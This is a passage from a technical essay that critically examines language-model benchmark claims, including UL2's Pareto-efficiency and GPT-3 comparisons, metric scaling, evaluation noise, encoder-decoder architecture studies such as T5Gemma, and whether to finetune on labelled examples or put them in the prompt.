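Tay and colleagues base their claim of Pareto efficiency on the larger models and use SuperGLUE scores for both axes. The finetuned scores are each model's best results on the development data.

| Model | Finetuned SuperGLUE | Zero-shot SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| ST-MoE 32B | 93.2 | 47.6 |
| PaLM 540B | 92.6 | 78.8 |
| UL2 20B, one checkpoint | 90.7 | 63.0 |
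| UL2 20B, best checkpoint for each task | 90.7 | 65.2 |
| T5 11B | 89.9 | 52.5 |
| PaLM 8B | 83.4 | 63.9 |

ST-MoE is a Google encoder-decoder trained only on span corruption. Each token uses only a few of its many "expert" sub-networks, so it has 269 billion parameters but takes about as much computation to run as an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. It has the best finetuned score, but its zero-shot score is close to the 47.1 that a model would get by always guessing the most frequent answer.

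PaLM 540B beats UL2 by a wide margin on both axes, and it also dominates T5 and PaLM 8B. Only ST-MoE and PaLM 540B are on the overall frontier, so UL2 is not Pareto-efficient among all the models in its own paper. UL2 can be Pareto-efficient only among models that need about as much computation, which here are T5 and PaLM 8B. It dominates T5 with either a single checkpoint or the best checkpoint for each task. It dominates PaLM 8B only with the best checkpoint for each task, because a single checkpoint scores 0.9 points lower than PaLM 8B zero-shot.

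That gap comes from MultiRC, a task of judging proposed answers to questions about a paragraph, on which PaLM 8B scored 47.5 and UL2 36.2. On the other seven tasks, the single UL2 checkpoint averages 66.8 and PaLM 8B averages 66.2. UL2 is therefore on the frontier of its compute class with or without MultiRC, but PaLM 8B is on it only if MultiRC is included.

The T5 row combines the finetuned score of the original T5 with the zero-shot score of a version that had extra language-modelling training, so a developer could not get both scores from one set of weights. The printed finetuned average is also slightly off, since T5's eight task scores average 90.3, not 89.9. Correcting it cuts UL2's finetuned lead from 0.8 points to about 0.5.

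Such a comparison includes only models with scores on both axes, which excludes some strong candidates. *GLaM* (2021) describes a family of decoder-only models from Google, some of them mixtures of experts, as ST-MoE is. The UL2 paper gives only zero-shot SuperGLUE scores for them. One, with 64 experts per layer, takes roughly as much compute to run as an 8-billion-parameter model and averages 66.5, higher than UL2 even with its best checkpoints. Tay and colleagues nevertheless write that UL2 outperforms all the other models in a similar compute class.

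They also list an average of 61.3 for an 8-billion-parameter GLaM without experts, but this includes a score of 44.0 on RTE, while *GLaM* reports 63.8 for that task. The 44.0 looks like a copying error because it is also the model's score on WiC. With the correct RTE score, the average rises to 63.8, which puts this model ahead of the single UL2 checkpoint as well.

### The claim that UL2 beats GPT-3

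One of the paper's most prominent results is that the 20-billion-parameter UL2 scores 65.2 on zero-shot SuperGLUE, compared with 61.2 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

| Task | GPT-3 175B | UL2 20B, best checkpoint for each task |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| CB | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 60.7 |
| ReCoRD | 90.2 | 88.1 |
| WSC | 65.4 | 80.6 |
| WiC | 0.0 | 55.2 |
| COPA | 91.0 | 88.0 |
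| MultiRC | 72.9 | 36.2 |
| Average | 61.2 | 65.2 |
| Average without WiC | 70.0 | 66.7 |

On WiC, the word-sense task, a model that always gives the same answer gets about 50%, so a score of zero can't measure ability. Brown and colleagues report 0.00 for all eight sizes of GPT-3 with no examples in the prompt, but 48.6 for the largest model with one example, so the zeros probably come from how they extracted or scored the answers. Without WiC, GPT-3 leads by 3.3 points. With the chance score of 50 on WiC instead of zero, it averages 67.5 and still leads.

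The MultiRC scores may also mix two metrics. GPT-3's 72.9 is an F1 score over all the proposed answers. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 judged every proposed answer correctly for only 27.6% of the questions. *GLaM* labels its MultiRC scores as F1, and they match several of the figures in the UL2 paper, so the rows that Tay and colleagues took from elsewhere seem to use F1 too. Tay and colleagues don't say which metric UL2's own 36.2 uses. If it is the share of fully correct questions, the matching figure for GPT-3 is 27.6, and UL2 leads again without WiC, by 66.7 to 63.5.

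The averages therefore don't settle which model is better. Brown and colleagues' own zero-shot average for GPT-3 is 58.2, because they follow SuperGLUE's rule of averaging the two metrics where a task has two. Without WiC, it rises to 66.6, close to UL2's 66.7, though UL2's average uses one metric per task. UL2 seems to have roughly matched a model nearly nine times its size, which is a good result but less than the UL2 paper claims.

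### Rescaling a measure

Dominance depends only on the order of scores within each measure. Applying a strictly increasing function f to a measure preserves that order, because f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≥ b. So the frontier is the same whether ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and whether a table lists perplexity or its negative logarithm.

Ranking models by their average score can give a different order when only the scale of one metric changes. With both metrics on a scale of 0 to 100, the span-corruption decoder averages (67.67 + 1.65) / 2 = 34.7 over the two axes of the first comparison, and the UL2 decoder averages 36.1. If ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 instead, the averages are 33.8 and 32.8, so the span-corruption decoder has the higher average.

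Percentage gains over a baseline remove the units, but which model ranks first then depends on the baseline. Against the causal decoder, UL2 has a plain mean gain of about 590%, compared with 536% for the equal mix. UL2's mean includes a gain of 3,150% on one-shot ToTTo, where the causal decoder scored 0.2 and the UL2 encoder-decoder scored 6.5. Against the T5-like baseline, the equal mix gains 103% on average and UL2 only 91%.

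The paper's own overall figure, +76.1%, comes from a normalisation that it doesn't spell out, but one simple formula comes very close to the printed totals. For score s, baseline b and the highest and lowest scores among the eleven models on each measure,

overall gain = average over the nine measures of (s − b) / (highest − lowest)

This formula gives 76.2% for UL2 and is within 0.7 points of every printed total against the GPT-like baseline. If Tay and colleagues used it, +76.1% means that, averaged across the measures, UL2's lead over the GPT-like model is 76% of the distance between the worst and the best model, not that UL2's scores are 76% higher.

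Such a score is less sensitive to baselines near zero, but it gives a lot of weight to measures on which all the models are close. The eleven models' scores on finetuned Schema-Guided Dialog are all within 0.66 points, so UL2's 0.3-point lead over T5 there counts for 45% of the range, more than its 4-point lead on one-shot XSum, which counts for 37%. Nearly a quarter of UL2's total gain over T5 comes from predicting ordinary text, on which T5 was far worse than every other model. A model's score also depends on the other models, because a new best or worst model changes the denominators.

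*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay et al., 2021) suggests the geometric mean as an alternative to the ordinary average. Because it multiplies scores, the ratio between two models' means stays the same whichever baseline the scores are divided by. Over the eight measures other than text prediction, UL2's geometric mean is 6% above that of the equal mix, but without one-shot XSum it would be about 4% below. The geometric mean also treats a rise from 5 to 10 as equal to a rise from 40 to 80, though a user may value them differently.

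### Models that no weighting can find

A team could skip finding the frontier and instead pick the model with the highest weighted average, using weights that reflect its priorities. If all the weights are positive, that model is always on the frontier. However, some models on the frontier don't have the highest average under any weights.

The one-shot scores of three encoder-decoders give an example.

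| Model | XSum | Schema-Guided Dialog |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 11.51 | 6.63 |
| Prefix language modelling | 6.50 | 7.11 |
| Equal mix | 5.13 | 8.70 |

None of UL2, the prefix model and the equal mix dominates another. The prefix model scores 0.48 points higher than UL2 on Schema-Guided Dialog but 5.01 lower on XSum, so it beats UL2 on a weighted average only if the weight on Schema-Guided Dialog is more than 10.4 times the weight on XSum. It beats the equal mix only if that ratio is below 0.86, so no choice of weights makes it beat both.

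On a chart, the prefix model sits below the straight line that joins the other two. The highest weighted average always belongs to a model on the outer edge of the plotted points, so no choice of weights would put the prefix model first. A team that needs at least 6 points on XSum and 7 on Schema-Guided Dialog would still choose the prefix model.

### Noise and the choice of checkpoint

Training the same model again can give a different score. Raffel and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.4 points between T5 runs. If UL2's small models vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.57 points. UL2's lead of 0.6 points over the equal mix is then about one standard deviation, and if the two recipes were equally good, UL2 would still lead by at least that much about one time in seven.

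The paper's experiments suggest more uncertainty than that. If the right finetuned SuperGLUE score for UL2 is variant F's 70.6 rather than 73.1, the equal mix joins UL2 on the two-axis frontier, and UL2 dominates only the prefix model.

Noise can wrongly add models to a Pareto frontier or remove them from it. Suppose one model is truly better than another on every measure, by one standard deviation of the measured difference. It will score higher on any single measure 84% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will appear to dominate the other model in 71% of experiments with two measures but only 21% with nine. One lucky score can therefore keep a worse model on the frontier, and this becomes more likely as measures are added.

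Choosing checkpoints after seeing the scores makes a model look better than it is. UL2's zero-shot average rises from 63.0 with a single checkpoint to 65.2 when Tay and colleagues take the best checkpoint for each task. About half of the rise comes from CB, which went from 41.1 to 50.0, or five more correct answers out of 56. Most of the rest comes from WiC, which went from 49.8, which is chance, to 55.2. They also picked the best mode token for each task, even for the single-checkpoint average.

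Even without any selection, sampling error from the small development sets alone gives an eight-task average a standard error of about one point, if the questions are independent draws. PaLM 8B's lead of 0.9 points over the single UL2 checkpoint is therefore too small to show which is better.

The finetuned scores have a similar problem, because each is the highest score a model reached on a task during finetuning, measured on the same data used to select it. Tay and colleagues advise readers not to worry much about the difference between development and test scores, which in their experience mostly agree. But *ST-MoE* (2022) reports an average of 91.2 on the test data, 2.0 points below the 93.2 in the UL2 paper, and ST-MoE's place on the overall frontier depends on its 0.6-point lead over PaLM 540B. If PaLM 540B loses less than 1.4 points on the test data, it stays above 91.2 and dominates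 every other model in the table.

The same model can have different scores in different papers. PaLM 62B has a finetuned average of 89.2 in the UL2 paper and 89.5 in the U-PaLM paper by Tay and colleagues. The differences can be larger when another team trains its own version. In *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022), a PaLM-style model with 8 billion parameters scored 80.7 after finetuning and 61.6 zero-shot, compared with 83.4 and 63.9 for the published PaLM 8B. For the zero-shot tests, the team used a model trained on 180 billion tokens of C4, less than a quarter of the number PaLM was trained on. UL2's single checkpoint dominates the team's 8B model but not the published PaLM 8B.

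### Cost as a measure

PaLM 540B dominates UL2 only if we ignore running cost. If cost is added as a third measure, UL2 returns to the frontier because it is much cheaper to run. But the cheapest model in a table is then always on the frontier, however bad its answers are. Comparing models only within a compute class, as Tay and colleagues do, avoids this problem but requires choosing the boundaries of the class.

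The result also depends on which resource is measured. The UL2 encoder-decoder beats both decoders on the two-axis frontier at roughly equal computation. But it has 335 million parameters to their 167 million each, so the decoders stay on the frontier if the resource is memory. The difference is much larger for models with experts. Increasing the number of experts per layer in GLaM from 1 to 256 barely changed the computation per prediction, but the memory needed to store the model grew with every expert. The GLaM model that outscored UL2 zero-shot is therefore a close competitor on computation, but it needs much more memory.

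### Win rate and hypervolume

A Pareto frontier doesn't rank the models on it or show how far ahead they are. Mean win rate ranks models by the share of head-to-head comparisons each one wins, over all rivals and all measures, with a tie counting as half a win. Each of the five small encoder-decoders is compared with four rivals on nine measures, which makes 36 comparisons.

| Encoder-decoder | Mean win rate | On the nine-measure frontier |
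|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 83% | Yes |
| Equal mix | 57% | Yes |
| UniLM | 42% | No |
| Prefix language modelling | 35% | Yes |
| Span corruption | 33% | No |

Like dominance, win rate depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling a measure doesn't change it. It also never ranks a model above one that dominates it. But it can rank a dominated model above one on the frontier, as it ranks UniLM above the prefix model. UniLM wins many comparisons because it ranks between second and fourth on eight of the nine measures, while the prefix model is first on finetuned XSum and second on two other measures, but last or next to last on the remaining six. Win rate also counts the prefix model's lead of 0.09 over UL2 on finetuned XSum the same as UL2's lead of 5 on one-shot XSum, and removing a weak model from the table can change the order of the rest.

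Hypervolume measures how far a frontier extends. On two axes, it is the area between the frontier and a reference point that represents a worthless model. If the reference point is 47.1 on SuperGLUE and 0 on ROUGE-L, the UL2 encoder-decoder covers (73.1 − 47.1) × 8.21 = 213.5. Without UL2, the equal mix would be the whole frontier and cover 178.9. UL2 therefore increases the area by 19%, which is more informative than saying that it dominates the equal mix.

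The choice of reference point can change which model has the larger hypervolume. In the comparison of finetuned and zero-shot SuperGLUE, with 47.1 as the reference on both axes, the single UL2 checkpoint has a hypervolume of 693 and PaLM 8B has 610. If a team considers zero-shot scores below 60 worthless and raises the zero-shot reference to 60, UL2 has 131 and PaLM 8B has 142. Hypervolume also undervalues models that are strong on only one axis. ST-MoE has the highest finetuned score, but it adds only 0.3 to PaLM 540B's hypervolume of 1,442.

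### The benchmark lottery

Every method so far takes the list of tasks as given. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this list often determines which model people consider best, an effect they call the benchmark lottery. Two of them, Mostafa Dehghani and Yi Tay, later led the UL2 project.

Their SuperGLUE experiment used the scores of about 55 models, mostly Transformer variants, on the eight tasks. They ranked the models by average score on every possible subset of the tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. The top three or top five models, in order, were different in almost 60 of the 70 cases.

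The same test applies to the first UL2 comparison, for which Tay and colleagues chose the three GEM tasks arbitrarily. These tasks can form seven sets of one, two or three. With finetuned SuperGLUE on the other axis, UL2 dominates the other encoder-decoders in the four sets that include XSum. In the three sets without XSum, both UL2 and the equal mix are on the frontier. Tay and colleagues write that their normalised gain is less susceptible to the benchmark lottery. Normalising limits the influence of any single large percentage, but it can't compensate for the choice of tasks.

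Dehghani and colleagues found similar effects outside language. In a suite of 19 image tasks, the ranking of 32 models on a single task had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with their ranking on the whole suite, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. In a suite for Transformers that handle long inputs, leaving out one task changed which model ranked first.

They also point out that averaging favours well-rounded models over those that excel at one task. That preference is a judgement about what users want, and many users of a finetuned model need only one task. One alternative they list is a robust version of average rank, which puts accuracies into bins of one percentage point and gives every model in a bin the same rank. A rule like this would stop the 0.12-point leads in UL2's results from counting.

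The choice of tasks is still a problem for newer benchmarks that test AI agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examines whether testing agents on a subset of tasks can reproduce the full benchmark's ranking at lower cost. It measures agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Random subsets did reasonably well on average, but in the worst case the correlation fell to −0.19 on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. Subsets chosen to fit existing results reached 0.99 on one benchmark but fell to 0.48 on SciCode in the worst case, because they were overfitted to the original agents and worked less well when the set of agents changed.

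## Whether architecture, objective or data causes the difference

Researchers disagree about why prompted and finetuned rankings differ. Tay and colleagues concluded that the objective may matter more than the architecture, which they see mainly as a choice about efficiency. Their UL2 decoder had a higher overall score than a T5-like encoder-decoder with twice as many parameters. Others credit the encoder's bidirectional attention. The pretraining data may matter too, since it could affect which tasks a model can learn from a prompt.

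UL2's scores don't establish whether architecture, objective or data causes the difference. Among the small encoder-decoders, changing the objective moved the finetuned SuperGLUE score by at most 3.8 points. Switching from a decoder to an encoder-decoder with the same objective raised the score by 4.3 to 9.1 points, but it also doubled the number of parameters. Every UL2 decoder except the causal baseline could read its input in both directions, so the other decoders differ from that baseline in attention mask as well as objective.

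### Matching parameters or matching compute

An encoder-decoder has about twice as many parameters as a decoder-only model that needs the same compute. Gemma 2 2B, a decoder-only model, has 26 layers and 2.0 billion parameters. An encoder-decoder with 26 layers in each stack takes about the same compute but has 4.0 billion parameters. If researchers match parameters instead, each stack has about 13 layers, and each token gets about half the processing.

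The factor of two also depends on the objective. Under span corruption, the encoder processes nearly the whole text and the decoder generates only a small part of it. In an example from *Block-Based Double Decoders*, an encoder-decoder with twice as many encoder layers as decoder layers uses only 21% less training compute than a decoder-only model with the same number of parameters.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, call it "arguably unfair" to give the encoder-decoder twice the parameters. They trained pairs of models with equal parameter counts, from 150 million to 8 billion, on about 1.6 trillion tokens, using prefix language modelling for the encoder-decoders and causal language modelling for the decoder-only models. They then instruction-tuned both types on Flan and averaged each model's scores over 13 tasks. They also tuned a version of each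 decoder-only model with the causal mask removed from the input ("two-way" in the table).

The 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder can be compared with the 8-billion-parameter decoder at equal size, or with the 4-billion-parameter decoder at roughly equal compute.

| Setting | Encoder-decoder 8B | Decoder 8B | Decoder 4B | Decoder 8B, two-way | Decoder 4B, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, base model | 20.0 | 31.1 | 28.1 | – | – |
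| Few-shot, base model | 35.1 | 43.4 | 38.8 | – | – |
| Zero-shot, instruction-tuned | 59.7 | 58.3 | 54.6 | 63.0 | 58.1 |
| Few-shot, instruction-tuned | 61.3 | 59.0 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 56.0 |

Before tuning, the decoders are well ahead whichever way the models are matched. After tuning, the encoder-decoder outperforms the 8B decoder without having more parameters, so the reversal in the BigScience study can't be entirely due to the encoder-decoder's larger size there. At 2 billion parameters, however, the tuned decoder still led by 3.7 points zero-shot.

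The two-way versions give the most direct evidence on reading direction, because they start from the same pretrained weights as the ordinary decoders and differ only in the mask during and after tuning. Averaged over the five model sizes, removing the mask added 4.1 points zero-shot and 3.0 few-shot. At 8 billion parameters, this put the decoder back ahead of the encoder-decoder. At equal compute, however, the encoder-decoder still led by 1.6 points zero-shot and 5.4 few-shot. Much of the encoder's benefit therefore seems to come from two-way reading, which a decoder can also do. *Bitune* (2024) describes a similar gain on question answering from a method that processes the prompt once with causal and once with two-way attention, using few new parameters.

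Zhang and colleagues suspect that the decoders have an early lead because causal pretraining more closely matches the way the tests prompt a model, not because the decoders are more capable. Their experiment can't confirm this because the objective changed along with the architecture. The encoder-decoders were also scored on 0.8 trillion tokens, half as many as the decoders. The team reports each tuned model's best results, which makes gaps of a point or two unreliable.

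### Evidence that the objective matters separately

*Block-Based Double Decoders* helps separate the effect of a two-stack design from that of the objective it usually comes with. The double decoder has two stacks, but both are causal, and the training loss covers every token. The paper compares it with a decoder-only model and a span-corruption encoder-decoder, with parameters and training tokens matched. After pretraining, all three were briefly trained to continue a text from its beginning, so that their losses were comparable.

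At the largest size, 100 million parameters and 1 billion tokens, the double decoder's loss was about 0.2 nats worse than the decoder's. The encoder-decoder's was about 0.7 nats worse, or roughly twice the perplexity. Dividing a model into two stacks therefore need not increase the loss much, and the paper attributes the larger gap to span corruption, which computes the loss on only about 15% of the tokens. However, these runs are very small, with about a thirtieth of the text used in UL2's smallest comparison. The test also favours models trained to continue text, which span corruption trains least.

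The best architecture can also depend on the objective. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden positions over several steps, usually a block at a time. These models need several times as much pretraining compute as ordinary next-token predictors to perform equally well. Replacing the usual decoder-only network with an encoder-decoder reduced that multiple from 9.6 to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens, and from 5.9 to 4.6 for blocks of 8. For next-token prediction, Zhang and colleagues found that decoder-only models made better use of large amounts of compute.

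### T5Gemma

*Encoder-Decoder Gemma* is the most detailed test. A Google team converted already trained Gemma 2 models into encoder-decoders, later named T5Gemma. They removed the causal mask from the encoder and initialized the new cross-attention layers, which connect the decoder to the encoder, with copies of the self-attention weights. They then continued pretraining on up to 2 trillion tokens of Gemma 2's data. The 9B-9B model has a 9B encoder and a 9B decoder.

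One version used prefix language modelling with knowledge distillation, in which a model learns both to predict the text and to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. Another used UL2's mixture without distillation, because the teacher's probabilities are hard to fit to UL2's format.

The team averaged base models' zero-shot and few-shot results over a broad set of tasks. It did the same for instruction-tuned models over a different set, so the two averages are not comparable. For finetuning, it put a classification head on the vector of the last input token and used the seven SuperGLUE tasks other than ReCoRD. The table compares Gemma 2 with the prefix version. RLHF is a later stage of training that rewards answers people prefer.

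| Score | Gemma 2 2B | 2B-2B | Gemma 2 9B | 9B-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, base model | 47.9 | 49.7 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Prompted, after instruction tuning and RLHF | 39.0 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 64.5 |
| SuperGLUE, finetuned from the base model | 75.5 | 88.1 | 82.5 | 91.4 |
| SuperGLUE, finetuned after RLHF | 86.2 | 87.9 | 89.8 | 91.4 |

Converting a base model to an encoder-decoder barely changes its prompted score but raises its finetuned score by 12.6 points at 2B and 8.9 at 9B. This seems to be strong evidence that the architecture causes the gain, and extra parameters explain less of it than one might expect. The classification head in the converted models uses the encoder's output, so the decoder isn't used for SuperGLUE predictions. The 9B-9B model has 16.7 billion parameters, but only the 8.3 billion in its encoder produce the answer, the same number as in Gemma 2 9B. A smaller decoder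 therefore made little difference, with the 9B-2B model scoring 90.2.

The last row makes the result less impressive, because after RLHF the gap shrinks to 1.7 points at 2B and 1.6 at 9B, mostly because Gemma 2 improves. One plausible reason is that the head reads the causal model's last vector, which is trained to predict the next token and may be a poor summary of a question and a paragraph until later training teaches the model to answer questions. The small decoder-only models that the team trained for comparison also suggest that the head understates what decoders can do. Their finetuned SuperGLUE scores rose only from 67.6 to 70.7 as their size grew from 15 million to 780 million parameters, while those of their converted versions rose from 69.8 to 84.4. Finetuning the decoders to write the label as a word would have tested this, since they were pretrained to predict text.

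The team ran two controls at 2B. To check whether extra training alone explains the gains, it trained Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens. This raised the model's prompted score to 48.6, compared with 49.7 for the converted model, so extra training could account for some of the converted model's small lead. To isolate the effect of the encoder reading in both directions, the team also converted a model but kept its encoder causal.

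| Model | Prompted, base | Prompted, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| 2B-2B with a causal encoder | 45.6 | 41.7 |
| 2B-2B with a two-way encoder | 49.7 | 46.4 |

Bidirectional attention accounts for 4.7 of the 7.4 points gained after instruction tuning. The other 2.7 could come from the doubled parameters, the separate stacks or the extra pretraining. They are harder to attribute because Gemma 2 also had RLHF and the converted models in this table did not. For the base models, bidirectional attention accounts for the entire gain, because the causal conversion scored lower than the original. The ablation doesn't cover SuperGLUE, where conversion had the largest effect.

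Conversion doesn't help every kind of task. At 2B, it raised the score on GSM8K's word problems from 23.7 to 41.7, and the score on DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, from 53.3 to 61.4. But it lowered the score on TriviaQA, which asks for facts that the prompt doesn't contain, from 60.1 to 51.2. At 9B, the TriviaQA score fell by only 1.4 points. These results roughly fit the idea that conversion helps by making the model read the input more thoroughly, which can't supply a missing fact.

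The team also trained a 2B-2B model from scratch on 8 trillion tokens. It scored 2.6 points lower than the converted model when prompted as a base model, and 3.8 points lower on SuperGLUE after instruction tuning. Causal pretraining evidently still helped after the conversion, as it did for the encoders that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained.

### UL2 against prefix language modelling

T5Gemma also compares two objectives within one architecture. It concludes that UL2 gives better representations for SuperGLUE, while prefix language modelling with distillation gives better generative models. When the base models were finetuned, the UL2 versions scored higher on SuperGLUE in five of seven sizes, tied in one and lost in one. On the tests of instruction-tuned models, prefix language modelling with distillation scored higher in five of seven sizes, by as much as 4.0 points at 2B-2B.

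The evidence on base models is weaker. Prefix modelling led in four of the seven sizes, but UL2 led in both balanced Gemma 2 conversions, by 0.4 points at 2B-2B and 0.8 at 9B-9B. The team tried to combine the strengths of the two objectives by averaging the two models' weights, which gave similar or much worse results. Training with UL2 and switching to prefix modelling for the last 10% improved the instruction-tuned score but lowered the other two. Some trade-off between the regimes therefore remains even when the architecture is held constant.

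On SuperGLUE, the objective matters much less than conversion. The two objectives differ by at most one point for base models, while conversion adds 8.9 points or more at 2B and 9B. The objective matters more after instruction tuning, with prefix modelling 4.0 points ahead at 2B-2B. But this advantage may come from distillation, since only the prefix version had a teacher model.

Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) partly separated the two in *T5Gemma 2*. They converted Gemma 3 models and added a UL2 version with distillation. The table gives prompted scores after continued pretraining.

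| Model | Prefix modelling with distillation | UL2 with distillation | UL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M-270M | 30.1 | 30.5 | 30.6 |
| 1B-1B | 38.8 | 40.2 | 39.8 |

At these sizes UL2 does better than distilled prefix modelling, whether or not UL2 is distilled too. T5Gemma's small models showed the reverse. Distillation changed UL2's scores by less than half a point. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues argue that its effect depends on the capacities of the teacher and the student, and they dropped it because loading the teacher's data took a lot of resources. They didn't test prefix modelling without distillation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the teacher helps or hurts that objective.

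The "UL2" mixture in T5Gemma 2 also differs from the original. One denoiser, which hides the last 75% of the text, gets fourteen times the share of each of the others and makes up more than three quarters of the training. Tay and colleagues gave their version of this denoiser about 14% of the training and had it hide only a quarter of the text. The newer mixture is mostly prefix language modelling with some infilling, so its success is little evidence about the original proportions.

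The larger comparison in *T5Gemma 2* shows the same pattern on factual recall. Converting Gemma 3 4B lowered its TriviaQA score from 65.7 to 53.1 but raised its DROP score from 60.3 to 66.7. After light instruction tuning, the converted model had higher averages than Gemma 3 4B for reasoning (37.7 against 35.1) and for science and code (63.1 against 60.9), although Gemma 3 4B had gone through much more extensive training.

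### What theory predicts about the data

Differences in training data can't explain the gaps in these controlled comparisons, because the models in each pair were trained on the same text. They could explain gaps between models from different developers, and theorists have begun to work out how training data might affect few-shot performance.

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, treat pretraining data as a mixture of tasks. To produce each training sequence, one first draws a task θ from a distribution π and then draws examples of that task. At test time, the model sees T examples of a task θ* and has to work out which task it is. They assume that the model makes the best possible use of π, as a perfect Bayesian reasoner would, and that π gives θ* a density above zero. Their main result on identifying the task is a bound on the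 expected error:

error ≤ (1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ)T) × log(1/π(θ*)) + terms that hardly depend on π

Here ρ is a fixed parameter of the error measure, between 0 and 1. The rarer the task was in pretraining, the more examples the prompt needs. A heavy-tailed distribution helps with unfamiliar tasks because it gives them more probability. Suppose tasks are single numbers centred on zero and the test task is 10. Ignoring constants, the first term is about 100/T if π has the tails of a bell curve, and about 9/T if π is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails are much heavier.

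Heavy tails also raise the upper bound on the gap between a model's training error and its error on new tasks, as does strong dependence among the items in a sequence. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pretraining tasks. Azizian and Hasan checked these predictions by training transformers on numerical problems, not natural language. In linear regression, heavy-tailed training did better on test tasks far from the centre when pretraining tasks were unlimited, but this advantage disappeared with few tasks. In a problem with long-range dependence, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, but barely changed it when the dependence was weaker.

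Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, ask what happens when test tasks differ from pretraining tasks. Their model is a simplified attention layer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each task is a list of d regression weights, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance C_train in pretraining and C_test at test time. They assume that the number of weights, the prompt length and the amount of pretraining data are all very large, with fixed ratios between them. The test error is then a general term plus a misalignment term:

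misalignment = trace(C_test × K) / d

The matrix K depends on C_train, the amount of pretraining data, the prompt length and the noise. It is small in directions where pretraining tasks varied a lot and large where they varied little. In an invented example with two directions, K is 0.1 in the common direction and 0.5 in the rare one, and the test tasks have a total variance of 2. The misalignment is then (2 × 0.1)/2 = 0.1 if the test tasks vary only in the common direction, and (2 × 0.5)/2 = 0.5 if they vary only in the rare one.

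The formula also predicted which test tasks would be hard for a standard two-layer transformer, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.39 for a similarity measure that ignores the limits of finite data. One consequence is that adding more distinct pretraining tasks can make few-shot performance worse if the test tasks are badly aligned with them. Another is that training on the test distribution itself is not always best. Letey and colleagues find that when the model sees few distinct tasks, a distribution concentrated on fewer directions can work better, and that the benefit fades as the number of tasks grows. This fits the trade-off that Azizian and Hasan describe, in which a broad distribution helps only when there are enough tasks to learn from.

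Both theories are about in-context learning with numbers. Neither includes an encoder, a choice of pretraining objective or a finetuning stage, so neither can explain why one model would do worse than another when prompted but better after finetuning. They give a reason to distrust few-shot comparisons between models trained on different text, such as UL2 and PaLM 8B, because some of the difference in scores could come from how often each model's training data contained something like the test tasks.

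## Whether labelled examples help more in the prompt or in the weights

A developer with labelled examples can put them in the prompt or finetune on them. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about which works better, partly because many of them gave one method an advantage.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of finetuning and prompting uses the same pretrained model and the same examples for both. Researchers also have to properly tune the learning rate and number of passes for finetuning, and the wording, order and number of examples for prompting. The metric has to mean the same thing in both cases, and average loss on the right answers doesn't, because finetuning changes the weights while prompting changes the input.

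Early comparisons broke at least one of these rules. Brown and colleagues compared few-shot GPT-3 with finetuned models that were far smaller and had far more labels. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that compared GPT-3 with a finetuned model one five-hundredth its size and concluded that prompting is more robust. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that favoured prompting after finetuning for only one to five passes over the data. In its own experiments, the median best number of passes was 7.5 for Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3 models.

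The best-known early result in favour of finetuning has a similar problem. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) started from T0, the instruction-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters. Its method, T-Few, freezes the model's weights and trains only a few small vectors that rescale its activations. Each activation x becomes l · x, where l starts at 1, so training begins from the unchanged model. T-Few also adds loss terms that lower the probability of the wrong answer options, and it uses the same settings for every task. The table gives median accuracy on nine datasets that T0 had not trained on, with 20 to 70 labelled examples each, and compute in trillions of operations.

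| Method | Accuracy | Compute per answer | Compute for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few (T0 11B, finetuned) | 72.4 | 1.1 | 27,000 |
| T0 11B, zero-shot | 66.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-3 175B, few-shot | 66.6 | 1,400 | 0 |
| GPT-3 13B, few-shot | 60.3 | 100 | 0 |

The compute estimates assume 41 examples of 98 tokens each, plus 103 tokens for the question and its answer options, or 4,121 tokens per prompt. At two operations per parameter per token, GPT-3 needs 2 × 175 billion × 4,121, or about 1.4 quadrillion operations, per prompt. The whole T-Few training run takes about as many operations as answering 20 questions this way. If the server reuses its computations for the examples, GPT-3 needs about one-fortieth as many operations per answer, but still some 30 times as many as T-Few.

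The accuracy comparison is less clear because the models differ. Zero-shot T0 already matched few-shot GPT-3, so instruction tuning on related tasks had closed the gap before any few-shot finetuning. Liu and colleagues couldn't make a useful comparison within T0 either. It did worse with examples in its prompt than without, probably because its instruction tuning had used only zero-shot prompts. They did show that finetuning on a few dozen examples can raise the accuracy of a good instruction-tuned model by 5.5 points, for about $2 of computing on one task. On RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labels each, T-Few scored 75.8%, against 73.5% for the human baseline and 62.7% for GPT-3.

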